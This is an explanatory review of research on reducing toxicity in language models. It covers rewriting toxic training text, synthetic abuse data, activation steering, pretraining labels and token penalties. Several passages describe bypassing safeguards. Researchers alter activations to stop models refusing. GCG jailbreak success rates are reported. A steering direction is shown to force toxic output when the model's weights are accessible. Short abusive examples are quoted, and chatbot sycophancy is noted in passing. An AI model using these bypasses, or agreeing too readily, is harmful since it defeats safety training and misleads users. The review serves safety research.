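Some of the published rewrites change what people meant. One 4chan user accused another of wanting foreigners to swarm the country and destroy its national identity. In the rewrite, the first user says the second seems "concerned about immigration and its potential impact on national identity", which is close to the opposite. The second user's sarcastic answer now begins "I understand your concern."

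The rewrite turned a quarrel into a sympathetic exchange. A model trained on many such exchanges might learn to agree too readily, which chatbots already tend to do.

Rewriting both messages also removes the hostility, so it can't replace the examples of calm replies to hostility that filtering may remove. A developer could instead rewrite only the toxic replies, but Jiang and colleagues didn't test this.

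### Soft contrastive decoding

A small model may leave toxic words in place even when the prompt tells it to remove them. The 2026 method in *Detoxification for LLM* corrects the rewriter as it chooses each token. It works as follows:

1. The researchers train a "toxic model" with 0.5 billion parameters on hate speech, so that it gives abusive words a high probability.
2. A rewriter with 3 billion parameters receives a toxic text and an instruction to reword it.
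3. Before the rewriter chooses each token, a program compares its probabilities with the toxic model's, and lowers the rewriter's scores for the tokens that the toxic model favours most by comparison.
4. The rewriter produces 18 versions of the text, three at each of six levels of randomness. The program keeps the version with the best average of two scores, one for being non-toxic and one for similarity to the original.

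The third step is called soft contrastive decoding. A language model gives every possible next token a raw score, or logit, and converts the logits into probabilities. The program first measures the difference δ between the two models' probabilities and turns it into a strength between 0 and 1:

α = ln(1 + δ) / (1 + ln(1 + δ))

It then changes the logit of each selected token:

new logit = rewriter's logit − α × |toxic model's logit|

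The strength α also determines how many tokens the program selects, from ten up to half the vocabulary. When the two models largely agree, the program changes little.

Suppose the rewriter is choosing between "idiot", with a logit of 5, and "person", with a logit of 4.5. It would choose "idiot" 62% of the time. If δ is 1, α is about 0.41. If the toxic model gives "idiot" a logit of 6, its new logit is 5 − 0.41 × 6, or about 2.5, and its probability falls to about 12%. The size of the penalty is partly arbitrary, because adding the same number to all of the toxic model's logits would change the penalty without changing that model's probabilities.

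Ordinary contrastive decoding rules out every token less than a tenth as probable as the rewriter's first choice, then adjusts the logits of all the others. This can exclude words the rewriter needs to stay close to the original. The soft version neither rules out nor adjusts unselected tokens.

### Does the rewritten text produce a better model?

The researchers trained four existing models further on the rewritten text, then had each write 25 continuations of every ToxiGen prompt. The table compares the models before and after this training. Variety is the number of distinct word pairs relative to the length of the output.

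| Model | Toxicity probability | Variety | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | 0.54 → 0.18 | 0.43 → 0.22 | 31.8% → 30.8% |
| LLaMA2-7B | 0.59 → 0.16 | 0.41 → 0.21 | 40.9% → 38.6% |
| OPT-6.7B | 0.79 → 0.16 | 0.42 → 0.25 | 34.1% → 32.8% |
| Falcon-7B | 0.59 → 0.13 | 0.43 → 0.21 | 39.3% → 35.1% |

(The paper's abstract gives a fall from 0.42 for GPT2-XL, but 0.42 is the score of the best earlier method.)

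Toxicity fell sharply, but the output also became much less varied. The researchers attribute the loss of variety to milder vocabulary. A lack of variety in the training text doesn't explain it, because the rewritten texts had slightly more distinct word pairs than the originals. The output also became less fluent by the paper's measure, with LLaMA2-7B's perplexity rising from 7.5 to 18.4.

These results provide little evidence about pretraining on a rewritten corpus, which is the method's intended use. The researchers trained the models on only 640 rewritten texts, after ordinary pretraining on unfiltered data. They also used the same classifier, Detoxify, to choose the rewrites and to grade the models, so the evaluation is circular.

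It is also unclear how much soft decoding adds. For GPT2-XL, text rewritten with a prompt alone lowered the toxicity probability only to 0.48, and adding soft decoding lowered it to 0.26. For the three larger models, prompting alone lowered it to between 0.18 and 0.25. On LLaMA2-7B, ordinary contrastive decoding lowered it to 0.15, slightly below the result of any soft version. With a 7-billion-parameter rewriter, contrastive decoding made almost no difference. Developers with a capable rewriter may therefore need only a good prompt.

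Other errors are harder to fix with a better rewriter. One original text used a slur to say that Jewish people were in charge. The rewrite, "the Jews have taken control", removed the slur but kept the conspiracy theory. Such a rewrite gets a high similarity score because the meaning has hardly changed. When the claim itself is harmful, a rewriter can't both keep the meaning and remove the toxicity, so a developer has to either delete the text or knowingly keep it.

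The opposite error also occurs. An obscene complaint about foreigners became "Foreigners just don't bother me", a reversal of its meaning.

### What rewriting costs

Rewriting takes much more computation than filtering. Jiang and colleagues estimate that in the worst case, it takes about a third as much computation as training a model on the same data. That is the usual ratio between running and training a model, if the rewriter is as large as the model being trained. But the rewriter must also read the original text, which could double the figure.

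A developer can use less compute by rewriting only the text that a classifier flags. In the earlier example, a filter flagged 84,000 of a million documents. Rewriting those would take about 3% to 6% of the compute used for the training run, if they were of average length. Smaller rewriting models could reduce this further. In the tests on personal information, a small Gemini model trained on 10,000 examples outperformed Gemini 1.5 Pro. The developer can also reuse the rewritten corpus for later models.

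False alarms would do less damage too. The filter in that example flagged 48,000 harmless documents, which a rewriter would reword or leave alone instead of deleting. But rewording could still erase the way some people write. *Detoxification for LLM* notes that its rewriter removed non-standard spellings along with toxic words. Neither team tested text in African American English.

### Can models write realistic abuse?

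Classifiers and detoxifiers need toxic examples, which are scarce and unpleasant to collect. Pletenev, Moskovskiy and Panchenko (2025), in *‹think› So let's replace this phrase with insult... ‹/think›*, tested whether models could write them. The researchers took the polite sentences from ParaDetox, an English collection of toxic sentences that crowdworkers had reworded politely, and had open models turn them back into toxic ones. The models would normally refuse, so the researchers altered their internal activations to prevent this. They also had the models add abuse to negative film reviews.

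They then trained a detoxifier on each set of pairs and tested each detoxifier on toxic sentences written by people. The joint score combines measures of whether the output is non-toxic, how well it keeps the original meaning and how fluent it is.

| Toxic side of the training pairs | Joint score | Distinct insults in training | Distinct insults left in the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written by people | 0.481 | 390 | 34 |
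| Written by models from polite ParaDetox sentences | 0.428–0.459 | 293–367 | 36–45 |
| Written by models from film reviews | 0.322–0.362 | 326–386 | 40–49 |

Every detoxifier trained on machine-written abuse did worse than the one trained on human-written abuse, by 5% to 11% with the ParaDetox sentences and by 25% to 33% with the film reviews.

Pletenev and colleagues blame a lack of variety. One model used a single swear word 15,413 times, almost five times as often as its next most common. In the human data, the most common swear word appeared 6,080 times, less than twice as often as the next.

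But the text the models started from affected the results more than the number of distinct insults did. One set based on film reviews had 386 distinct insults, nearly as many as the human data, but its detoxifier scored only 0.338. A set based on ParaDetox had 293, and its detoxifier scored 0.451. Film reviews are unlike the test sentences, and adding abuse to an already negative review often changed its meaning. The human data also had an advantage because it came from the same collection as the test.

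The paper also reports a "human evaluation", but the judge was GPT-4.1. It chose the detoxifier trained on human data in 51% to 62% of the comparisons that were not ties. At the lower end, the difference is negligible.

Machine-written abuse may work better for training classifiers, especially if it is based on real abuse. In *AugmenToxic*, Bodaghi, Fung and Schmitt (2025) started with 16,225 toxic comments and 143,346 harmless ones. They trained a model to paraphrase the toxic comments, rewarding it when Perspective API gave the paraphrase a high score and penalising it for drifting too far from its original way of writing. The model produced 122,951 new toxic examples, nearly balancing the two groups. Classifiers trained on the larger dataset did better than those trained on the original comments with extra weight on the toxic ones.

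The new examples are less useful than 122,951 new human comments would be, because they all derive from the same 16,225 comments. The researchers also counted a paraphrase as toxic if it scored above 0.3, a low threshold that could include harmless sentences. Anyone repeating the method after Perspective closes will need another source of rewards.

### Writing only the clean half

Moskovskiy, Sushko and colleagues (2025), in *SynthDetoxM*, got a better result from machine-written text. They collected real toxic sentences in German, French, Spanish and Russian and had nine open models reword them politely. They discarded refusals and rewrites that removed too little toxicity. For each sentence, they kept the remaining rewrite that scored best for low toxicity and similar meaning. This gave them 4,000 pairs in each language.

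The researchers compared these pairs with MultiParaDetox, a dataset in which people wrote both sides of each pair. It has only 400 training pairs per language. It has none in French, so the comparison covered the other three languages. They trained the same model on each dataset and tested it on human-written pairs.

| Training data | German | Spanish | Russian |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 human-written pairs per language | 0.446 | 0.344 | 0.472 |
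| 400 pairs with machine-written clean sides | 0.460 | 0.402 | 0.475 |
| 4,000 pairs with machine-written clean sides | 0.482 | 0.470 | 0.546 |

At equal size, the machine-written versions had a clear lead only in Spanish. Much of the full synthetic dataset's advantage comes from having ten times as many pairs, which is still a benefit because machine-written pairs are cheap to produce. Another table in the paper gives different scores for what appear to be the same models, with larger leads at equal size. In comparisons judged by GPT-4o, the output of the model trained on the full synthetic dataset was preferred 59% of the time, against 19% for the model trained on human pairs.

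### Do the results conflict?

Pletenev and colleagues used machine-written toxic sentences and human-written polite ones, while *SynthDetoxM* does the reverse.

This difference matters because a detoxifier learns to turn toxic text into polite text. Its users will give it real abuse, so its training data needs to cover the range of insults, misspellings and slang that people use. If it has mostly seen one swear word, it may not recognise others. It needs only one acceptable polite version of each toxic example, which a model can write, and these versions can all be in the same style.

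Language probably doesn't explain the different results. *LLMs to Replace Crowdsourcing For Parallel Data Creation?* (Moskovskiy, Pletenev and Panchenko, 2024) had already tested machine-written polite sentences in English. A detoxifier trained on these sentences matched one trained on human data in automatic tests and did better when people judged the output.

The synthetic text was also compared with far more human-written data in English, where ParaDetox has about 11,000 pairs, than in German, Spanish and Russian, which had 400 pairs each. Machine-written text is most useful where human data is scarce.

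Even polite rewrites need careful selection. In *Text Detoxification*, Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) criticise an earlier dataset because ChatGPT, which wrote its polite versions, tended to rewrite whole sentences and lose their meaning. On ParaDetox, a detoxifier trained on that dataset scored 59 out of 100 for similarity to the original, compared with 77 for rewrites by people. Choosing among several models' attempts, as Moskovskiy and colleagues did, helps to preserve the meaning.

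### Is synthetic text less varied in general?

Models use less varied wording than people even when the subject isn't toxic. *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets* (Schaffelder and Gatt, 2025) compared human answers to general questions with answers from 12 models. On a scale where 100 means no overlap in wording, the human answers scored 89.15 and the models' answers 79.60. The models' answers were about three times as long, which may account for part of the gap. Larger models were no more varied than smaller ones. The human and model answers were almost equally varied in meaning (0.971 for people and 0.951 for models).

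The models' vocabulary also grew more slowly than that of human text as the amount of text increased. The researchers describe this growth with Heaps' law, V = K × n^β, where V is the number of different words in a text of n tokens, and K and β depend on the kind of text. Small differences in β matter at the scale of a training corpus. If β were 0.7 for human text and 0.6 for synthetic text, a thousandfold increase in text would multiply the number of different words by 126 for human text and by 63 for synthetic text.

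A model trained on such narrow text can become narrow too. The researchers trained copies of Llama 3.1 8B on different sets of answers and measured how predictable the copies' replies were to the original model. Average perplexity, which is lower for more predictable text, was 1.26 after training on answers from one model, 1.38 after training on answers from four, and 2.68 after training on human answers. Using several models helps, but makes up only a small part of the difference between one model's answers and human answers.

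*Synthetic Data Characterization via Training Dynamics* (Lago, Ezquerro and Vilares, 2026) describes a related danger called model collapse, in which models trained on synthetic text gradually lose the ability to represent rare events. Calm replies to abuse are rare, so synthetic conversations are likely to contain too few of them unless developers ask for them.

Starting from real text prevents some of this loss of variety, but only in the parts that people wrote. The rewritten 4chan messages stayed varied because their topics and details came from 100,000 real discussions. The toxic versions of ParaDetox sentences also started from real text, but the models added the insults, which were repetitive.

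### Where people are still needed

People have to supply real abusive text and label which of it is toxic. Moskovskiy and colleagues used only sentences that annotators had marked as toxic. Their prompts also included human-approved rewrites as examples. No such rewrites existed for French, so annotators wrote ten.

Training a model to rewrite toxic text can take relatively little human-written data. Yu and colleagues trained a detoxifier on at most 20% of ParaDetox's human-written training pairs, after discarding pairs whose two sentences differed too much in meaning. They then trained it further on toxic sentences without human rewrites, rewarding it for low toxicity and for staying close to the original meaning. They report better results than earlier methods that used all the pairs.

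Tests need more human effort. *Multilingual and Explainable Text Detoxification with Parallel Corpora* (2024) had experts and native speakers review 1,000 pairs in each of nine languages, and reserved 600 pairs per language for testing. Researchers needed human-written tests like these to find that machine-written abuse trains worse detoxifiers.

It is less clear whether people must check individual rewrites. *LLM in the Loop* (2025) describes a dataset of reworded hate speech in which models took over the toxicity and meaning checks that crowdworkers had done before, and reports that the models did about as well as people. But automatic scores chose the rewrite that turned hostility towards foreigners into indifference, and a person reading a sample would probably have noticed the change.

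Veiled abuse needs the most human attention. *SynthDetoxM* covers only explicit toxicity, where a rewriter can often replace the offensive words and keep the rest. A veiled insult such as "You're surprisingly well-spoken for someone from that neighbourhood" has no offensive word to replace, and a polite paraphrase would still be insulting.

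## Is it better to keep some toxic text and control its effect?

Keeping some toxic text can produce a less toxic model than removing it, but only if the developer controls its effect. Developers can steer the finished model away from toxic output, label toxic text during pretraining, or include abuse in the training input without training the model to generate it. If they do none of these, the extra toxic text makes the model more toxic. Most of the evidence comes from models with about a billion parameters or fewer.

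Longpre and colleagues found an early hint that keeping toxic text can help. When they used an inverse filter to remove the least toxic text, the model answered questions better but also wrote more toxic text. *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* argues for adding toxic text on purpose. The Harvard researchers behind it suspected that a model trained on very little toxic text represents toxicity only vaguely, so post-training has nothing precise to suppress.

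### Entanglement

A language model turns each token it processes into lists of numbers called activations. Features of the text, such as toxicity, often correspond to directions in the space of activations. The model has to represent more features than it has dimensions, so these directions can't all be at right angles. Pushing the activations along one direction therefore also moves them along others, which has side effects on the model's output.

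The researchers define the entanglement of feature i as its largest overlap with any other feature j:

entanglement of i = max |vᵢ · vⱼ|, over all j other than i

Each v is an arrow of length 1 along a feature's direction, and vᵢ · vⱼ is the cosine of the angle between vᵢ and vⱼ. A feature's entanglement is 0 if it is at right angles to all the others, and 1 if it points in the same direction as another feature or in exactly the opposite direction.

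For example, suppose a model has only two dimensions for three features: toxicity, religion and politics. If their directions are evenly spaced, 120° apart, each feature has an entanglement of 0.5. Now suppose religion and politics are only 20° apart, and toxicity is at 80° to one and 100° to the other. Toxicity's entanglement falls to 0.17, while that of the other two rises to 0.94. Pushing the activations one unit away from toxicity now moves them 0.17 units along the religion direction instead of 0.5.

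A toy experiment tested whether more data about a feature makes it less entangled. The researchers trained a tiny model on sequences of four symbols, produced by three different rules. This gave 12 features to fit into four dimensions, so at least one feature had to have an entanglement of 0.43 or higher. They made one rule's sequences rarer than the others, to varying degrees, and trained the model ten times on each resulting dataset. When the sequences were very rare, their features were more entangled than the rest, which averaged about 0.8. As the sequences became more common, this difference almost disappeared.

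### Adding 4chan to the training data

Toxicity in a filtered corpus resembles the rare rule, so the researchers next added toxic text to real training data. They trained versions of Olmo-1B, an open model with a billion parameters, on text from C4 plus posts from 4chan. The 4chan share ranged from 0% to 25% in steps of five percentage points, and the total from 20.1 to 25.7 billion tokens. Every model was trained on the same amount of C4 text, so a shortage of clean text can't explain any harm.

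They then used probes to look for toxicity inside the models. A probe is a simple classifier that tries to tell toxic text from harmless text using only the activations of one part of the model. Each probe here used one attention head, a component that lets a token draw on earlier tokens. Olmo-1B has 384 of these heads. Probes on the model trained with 25% 4chan data were only about one percentage point more accurate on average than probes on the clean model, but more heads reached high accuracy, and steering uses those heads.

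This fits the entanglement explanation but doesn't confirm it. The researchers measured entanglement only in the toy model, and a more accurate probe doesn't show that toxicity overlaps less with other features.

### Steering the model away from toxicity

Activation steering changes a model's activations while it writes and leaves its parameters alone. The version in this study, called inference-time intervention, has three steps:

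1. Train a probe on every attention head, using texts that people have labelled as toxic or harmless.
2. Choose the 30 heads to change, favouring those with accurate probes.
3. As the model writes, shift the activations of those heads away from toxicity, by an amount that the developer sets.

The researchers tried three strengths on 3,000 prompts each from ToxiGen and RealToxicityPrompts. The table compares the clean model with the one trained on 10% 4chan. The toxicity scores are from Perspective API, scaled to 0–100, and the loss figures are for ordinary web text.

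| Steering | ToxiGen, clean | ToxiGen, 10% 4chan | RealToxicityPrompts, clean | RealToxicityPrompts, 10% 4chan | Loss, clean | Loss, 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.40 | 49.50 | 31.15 | 46.08 | 2.60 | 2.62 |
| Weak | 36.30 | 16.25 | 24.83 | 20.09 | 2.63 | 2.65 |
| Medium | 28.31 | 8.19 | 20.41 | 14.28 | 2.72 | 2.85 |
| Strong | 19.82 | 2.63 | 13.33 | 7.11 | 2.88 | 3.23 |

Without steering, the model trained with 4chan data was clearly more toxic than the clean model. Weak steering made it the less toxic of the two, cutting its ToxiGen score from 49.50 to 16.25, while the clean model's score fell only to 36.30. When 4chan made up more than 10% of the training data, toxicity under steering rose again but stayed below the clean model's.

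Strong steering nearly eliminated toxicity on ToxiGen but raised the 4chan model's loss from 2.62 to 3.23, equivalent to an increase in perplexity from about 14 to about 25.

The same strong steering also raised the 4chan model's loss more than the clean model's, by 0.61 compared with 0.28. This fits poorly with the entanglement explanation, which predicts fewer side effects when the direction for toxicity is less entangled with other features.

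Comparing the models at a similar loss is therefore fairer than comparing them at the same steering strength. With medium steering, the 4chan model had a loss of 2.85, close to the clean model's 2.88 with strong steering. The 4chan model was much less toxic on ToxiGen (8.19 against 19.82) but slightly more toxic on RealToxicityPrompts (14.28 against 13.33). The probes were trained on ToxiGen texts, which may be why the 4chan model did so much better on that benchmark.

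Results from preference training, which teaches a model to favour the better of two replies, give stronger support for adding toxic text. After DPO, a common form of this training, the model trained with 10% 4chan data was less toxic than the clean model, scoring 13.02 against 29.67 on RealToxicityPrompts and 27.45 against 38.86 on ToxiGen. Its loss was only slightly higher, at 2.73 against 2.71.

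Simpler methods gave mixed results. After supervised fine-tuning, the two models scored almost the same on ToxiGen, at 37.62 with 4chan data and 39.27 without. A prompt asking for respectful language lowered the 4chan model's score on RealToxicityPrompts from 46.08 to 24.84 but hardly changed the clean model's.

### How far does the result go?

The paper's claim to give "a definitive answer" on whether to filter toxic data is too strong. The models were small and were trained on less than 1% as much text as Dolma contains, and all the toxic text came from 4chan. A model might learn something different from insults in novels or news comments.

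The 10% figure may also overstate how much of the corpus was toxic. The researchers treat 4chan as almost completely toxic, but when Jiang and colleagues scored messages from /pol/, the board this data came from, the average Perspective score was only 0.19. With that average, at most 38% of messages can have scored 0.5 or more. If the same is true here, adding 10% 4chan may have made less than 4% of the corpus toxic by Perspective's standard, close to the 4.3% that Gehman and colleagues found in GPT-2's training data. A developer might therefore reach a similar level by leaving a web corpus unfiltered, without adding 4chan data.

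Better recognition of toxicity can't be the whole explanation either, because the models kept getting better at detecting toxicity as the 4chan share rose, but steering worked best at a 10% share. The researchers advise developers to find the right share by experiment.

Perspective is a poor measure of toxicity on ToxiGen in particular, because it often misses veiled abuse. A steered model might have stopped using slurs but remained hostile, and that would have been counted as a success.

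The researchers also attacked the models with GCG, a program that searches for strings of text that make a model comply with harmful requests. Under strong steering, the attack succeeded on 38.5% of 200 requests with the 4chan model and 46% with the clean one. This difference of 15 requests could be due to chance.

The method is riskiest for a developer who publishes a model's parameters, because anyone can then run the model without steering. On RealToxicityPrompts, the unsteered 4chan model's toxicity score was almost 50% higher than the clean model's. A company that keeps the model on its own servers can keep steering on at all times.

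### What later studies found

Two related studies, which measured compliance with harmful requests instead of rudeness, also found that training only on safe text can make a model behave worse. In *Safety Pretraining*, a model trained only on the safest documents complied with 43.8% of harmful requests, compared with 38.8% for a model trained on everything. Both models had been given safety training and then trained further on maths problems, which tends to weaken the effect of safety training.

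Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on 600 billion tokens, over 20 times as much text as the 4chan study used. With ordinary sampling, the base model trained only on safe text was the least safe of the four they compared. The other three trained on raw toxic text, rewritten versions of it that explained the harm, and examples of refusals. The result is therefore evidence against relying on filtering alone, but it doesn't show that adding raw toxic text makes a model safer.

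*Deep Ignorance* (2025) offers a speculative explanation for why filtering might work for some dangers and not for others. Removing scientific text can keep a model from learning dangerous facts because the model can't easily work them out for itself. Being abusive takes no precise knowledge, so a model can do it after seeing very little abuse, and it may need some understanding of abuse to avoid it.

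### Labelling toxic text

A developer can also keep toxic text and label the training text as "toxic" or "non-toxic". During pretraining, the model learns what usually follows each label. When someone later uses the model, the developer puts the "non-toxic" label in front of the prompt.

In *Adding Instructions during Pretraining* (2023), Prabhumoye, Patwary and colleagues at Nvidia tested two kinds of label. They split a corpus into samples of 2,000 tokens and scored each with Perspective API. They treated the samples that scored 0.5 or more (about 4%) as toxic and those that scored below 0.1 (about 35%) as non-toxic, and left the rest unlabelled.

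- MEDA adds a score to the start of a sample: "toxicity: 0.5" for toxic text and "toxicity: 0.1" for non-toxic text.
- INST adds a phrase, such as "This is a non-toxic post."

The researchers also left some toxic and non-toxic samples unlabelled so that the model could handle ordinary text. For comparison, they trained models on a filtered corpus, with the toxic samples replaced by non-toxic ones.

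INST lowered the toxicity probability by an average of 61% across four setups with models of up to 1.3 billion parameters, compared with 54% for MEDA and 17% for filtering. With an 8.3-billion-parameter model, the reductions were 69.5% for INST and 19.6% for filtering. This is some evidence that labels keep working as models grow.

The models with labels did as well as unfiltered ones on general tests and slightly better at detecting offensive text. So did the filtered models, which seems to conflict with Longpre and colleagues' finding that filtering harms toxicity identification. Replacing the removed text may explain the difference. When Prabhumoye and colleagues removed 2.5% of documents without replacing them, detection scores fell by 8% and the toxicity probability by only 4.6%. This result is inconclusive because it comes from one comparison between small models, and the researchers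 scored whole documents instead of samples.

The benefit depends on using the label. Without it, INST's improvement shrank by 54 percentage points, to almost nothing. Anyone who can choose the label can also choose the toxic one. Labelling saves no work over filtering, because developers still have to score the whole corpus.

Labels did less well in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*. On ToxiGen, INST scored 18.99, far below the clean model's 41.40. On RealToxicityPrompts, it scored 30.09, only slightly better than the clean model's 31.15. The two studies used different models, data and measures, so it isn't clear which result is more typical.

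In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) compared conditional training with filtering and other methods, using models with 124 million parameters trained on 3.3 billion tokens. Their conditional training puts a special "good" or "bad" token before each sentence, depending on its score from the classifier Detoxify. Labelling each sentence worked much better than labelling whole documents.

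The average toxicity score of unprompted text fell from 0.0141 with ordinary training to 0.0011 with conditional training. Filtering gave the second-lowest score, but it reduced accuracy on LAMBADA, which conditional training did not. The comparison is somewhat circular because the same classifier, Detoxify, labelled the training data and scored the output.

Labels worked best when they were used throughout pretraining. Models that trained normally on the first 50% or 90% of the data, and with labels only after that, remained more toxic. Korbak and colleagues also had another model write prompts designed to provoke abuse, using its most successful prompts to write new ones over ten rounds. The conditionally trained model resisted much better than the ordinary one, but its toxicity was still rising after the tenth round.

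*Safety Pretraining* describes a newer kind of label, a warning token that developers scatter through unsafe text at 5% of positions. As the model writes, a search program compares several possible continuations and discards the half most likely to lead to the warning token. Training on rewritten text, refusals and moral lessons had already lowered compliance with harmful requests from 38.8% to 20.0%, and adding the token and the search lowered it to about 8%. When the developers introduced the token only in fine-tuning, after ordinary pretraining, compliance was about 30%. Sam and colleagues likewise found that the search worked best when the model had seen the warning token from the start. Those models also separated safe from harmful text most clearly in their activations.

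### Reading abuse without learning to write it

Labelling toxic text still teaches a model to write abuse after a "toxic" label. Wang, Finlayson and colleagues (2025) avoid this in *Teaching Models to Understand (but not Generate) High-risk Data* by not rewarding the model for predicting toxic words during training. The model still reads those words and is trained to predict the harmless words that follow.

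In the cycling forum example, the model would read "Only an idiot would ride in this weather" without learning to produce the insult. It would still learn that "No need for name-calling" is a likely reply.

The researchers took a nearly finished Olmo-1B and replaced about 5% of its last 4 billion training tokens with Reddit posts that had failed Dolma's toxicity filter. One version of the method ignored the model's predictions of toxic tokens, and another penalised the model for giving them a high probability. Models trained with either version recognised toxic comments better and wrote much less toxic text than a model trained normally on the same posts. A model that saw only the harmless sentences from those posts got no better at recognising toxicity.

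That last comparison adds a control missing from the 4chan study, which did not train a model on extra harmless forum text. The result suggests that exposure to the abuse itself, and not just to more informal writing, improves recognition.

### Finding the tokens that cause toxicity

Both labelling and selective training rely on a classifier to decide which text is toxic. But a passage may affect the model much more or less than its apparent toxicity suggests. *IF-GUIDE* (Coalson, Bae and colleagues, 2025) instead estimates which parts of the training data make a model more likely to write toxic text.

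They use influence functions, which estimate how a model's behaviour would change if one training example counted slightly more. For a toxic completion c of a prompt q, the influence of training example x is:

influence = −∇ log p(c | q)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(x)

The symbol ∇ denotes a gradient, a list of how much a quantity changes as each parameter changes. The first gradient shows how the parameters affect the probability of the toxic completion, and the last shows how they affect the loss on the training example. H describes how the gradient of the overall training loss changes as the parameters change, and its inverse converts the training example's gradient into an estimated change in the parameters.

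Suppose a model has a single parameter, the first gradient is 2, H is 6 and the last gradient is −3. The influence is −2 × (1/6) × (−3) = 1. It is positive, so giving the example more weight would make the toxic completion more likely.

The standard method worked badly when Coalson and colleagues tested it on a model with 160 million parameters. They scored the training documents by their influence on toxicity, removed the top 10% and retrained the model, but toxicity fell by at most 10%. Removing half the documents lowered toxicity by a third but made the model much worse at predicting text. Many of the high-scoring documents were full of punctuation and common words, which help a model write any kind of text.

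The researchers made three main changes. They subtracted each example's influence on harmless completions from its influence on toxic ones, which largely cancelled out the effect of common words. They scored single tokens instead of documents. They then selected high-scoring tokens and their immediate neighbours, starting with the documents that had the most high-scoring tokens, up to 2% of the training data.

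During training, the model tries to minimise this loss:

loss = −Σ log p(ordinary tokens) + λ Σ log p(selected tokens)

The first part is ordinary training, which rewards the model for predicting the text. The second reverses the reward for the selected tokens, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The table shows how the methods treat a token that the model gives probability p.

| Method | Loss on an ordinary token | Loss on a toxic token |
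|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | −log p | −log p |
| Ignoring toxic tokens | −log p | 0 |
| The penalty that Wang's team used | −log p | −log(1 − p) |
| IF-Guide's penalty | −log p | λ log p |

IF-Guide's penalty, log p, falls without limit as p approaches zero, so the model can always lower its loss by making the toxic token even less likely. With −log(1 − p), the loss barely changes once p is close to zero. The lack of a limit may explain why training broke down when λ was above 1, with the models repeating the same tokens endlessly. The researchers set λ to 1.

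The table below gives results for a billion-parameter model trained on a billion tokens of web text. Toxicity probability comes from Detoxify, and the filters substituted clean text for what they removed.

| Method | Toxicity probability | Perplexity | LAMBADA accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.591 | 18.74 | 50.9% |
| Word-list filter | 0.448 | 18.48 | 49.8% |
| Classifier filter | 0.357 | 18.58 | 49.1% |
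| Preference training (DPO) | 0.433 | 19.14 | 54.4% |
| IF-Guide | 0.065 | 22.22 | 46.4% |

IF-Guide reduced toxicity far more than filtering or preference training did, but it also reduced general ability more. The loss of ability was much smaller when the researchers applied the method to models that had already finished ordinary pretraining. In those models, perplexity rose by at most 0.5%, and toxicity still fell several-fold.

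Detoxify also selected the toxic completions that guided the method, so the evaluation is partly circular. The method's advantage was smaller but still clear with a different classifier, built to detect veiled abuse. The toxicity probability fell from 0.563 to 0.230, compared with 0.410 for the classifier filter.

Calculating the influence of a billion tokens with a model of about a billion parameters takes 145 hours on one H100. The researchers cut this to 7.5 hours by simplifying the arithmetic and using a proxy model with 160 million parameters to select the tokens for the larger one. The choice of proxy changed the toxicity probability by at most 0.045.

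At that speed, scoring the three trillion tokens in Dolma would take about 22,500 chip-hours, or roughly $67,500 at $3 an hour. A company training a large model could afford that. But nobody knows whether such a small proxy could find the right tokens for a model hundreds of times its size. The largest model in the study had 2.8 billion parameters, and its proxy had one billion.

Coalson and colleagues argue that their models avoid toxic concepts entirely. In a billion-parameter model trained with the penalty, toxic words stayed improbable at every layer, while preference training lowered their probability only in the last three layers. The penalised models also resisted attack better. The GCG attack produced toxic text in 22% of attempts on one of them, compared with about 40% for both an ordinary model and one with preference training.

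But another of their experiments suggests that the model still represents toxicity and has learned to suppress it. They found a direction in its activations that separates toxic prompts from harmless ones. Pushing the activations one way along this direction changed nothing, but pushing them the other way raised the toxicity probability to 1.0, meaning that every prompt led to at least one toxic continuation. Anyone with access to the model's parameters could do the same.

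## Can training after pretraining remove toxicity instead?

Training after pretraining can make a model much less toxic without changing the corpus. A developer can also repeat it when a new problem appears, which is far cheaper than pretraining the model again. But experiments on fairly small models suggest that this training mostly suppresses the ability to write abuse rather than removing it. It still depends on human judgement, through the labels behind reward models, preference data and tests.

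### Rewarding civil replies

Reinforcement learning trains a model on its own replies. A program scores each reply, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely and low-scoring ones less so. Villate-Castillo and colleagues applied it to BlenderBot 1, a chatbot with only 90 million parameters.

Their scoring program combined three detectors, one for each form of toxicity. Perspective API looked for explicit toxicity, and a Microsoft classifier called ToxiGen HateBERT looked for implicit toxicity. A formula turned their outputs into P, the probability that a reply was toxic:

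ln(P / (1 − P)) = −0.99 + 5.46 × Perspective's score + 1.09 × T − 2.08 × N

T and N are HateBERT's outputs for "toxic" and "non-toxic". If Perspective scores a veiled insult at only 0.1, but T is 0.9 and N is 0.1, then P is 58% and the program counts the reply as toxic. When the formula did not flag a reply, a third detector, ToxDialogDefender, checked it together with the conversation so far. The researchers built this detector to catch replies that are toxic only in context, such as agreement with an insult.

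A toxic reply earned −1 and any other reply earned +1. A penalty then discouraged the chatbot from drifting too far from its original behaviour:

reward = (−1 or +1) − 0.2 × KL

KL, short for Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the chatbot's probabilities have moved from those of a frozen copy of the original. It is zero when the two models give identical probabilities.

Suppose a user writes that women can't drive. One update would go like this:

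1. The chatbot replies, "I agree, they should stay off the roads."
2. A detector marks the reply as toxic, for a score of −1.
3. The program compares the chatbot with the frozen copy. If KL is 0.5, the penalty is 0.1 and the total reward is −1.1.
4. The training algorithm, PPO (proximal policy optimisation), compares this with the reward it expected. If it expected 0.3, the reply was 1.4 worse than expected, so PPO makes each of its tokens slightly less probable in that context.

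If the chatbot had instead answered "My sister drives a bus and has never had an accident", with the same KL, the reward would have been 0.9, and PPO would have made that reply more probable.

This training needs prompts that provoke toxic replies. The researchers started with 139 million comments from 4chan's /pol/ board, narrowed them to 12 million, and tested the chatbot on 1.5 million of those. It gave toxic replies to 14.1% of them, which yielded about 210,000 such prompts. The rate had been 15.4% before the chatbot's supervised training on constructive conversations, so that training had made little difference.

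The researchers then ran reinforcement learning with different mixtures of prompts. They also varied whether the chatbot always chose the most probable token during training or picked randomly among probable tokens.

| Training | Toxic replies in the test | Coherence | Grammar and focus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 23.91% | 0.988 | 0.816 |
| 20% provoking prompts, most probable token | 10.89% | 0.990 | 0.825 |
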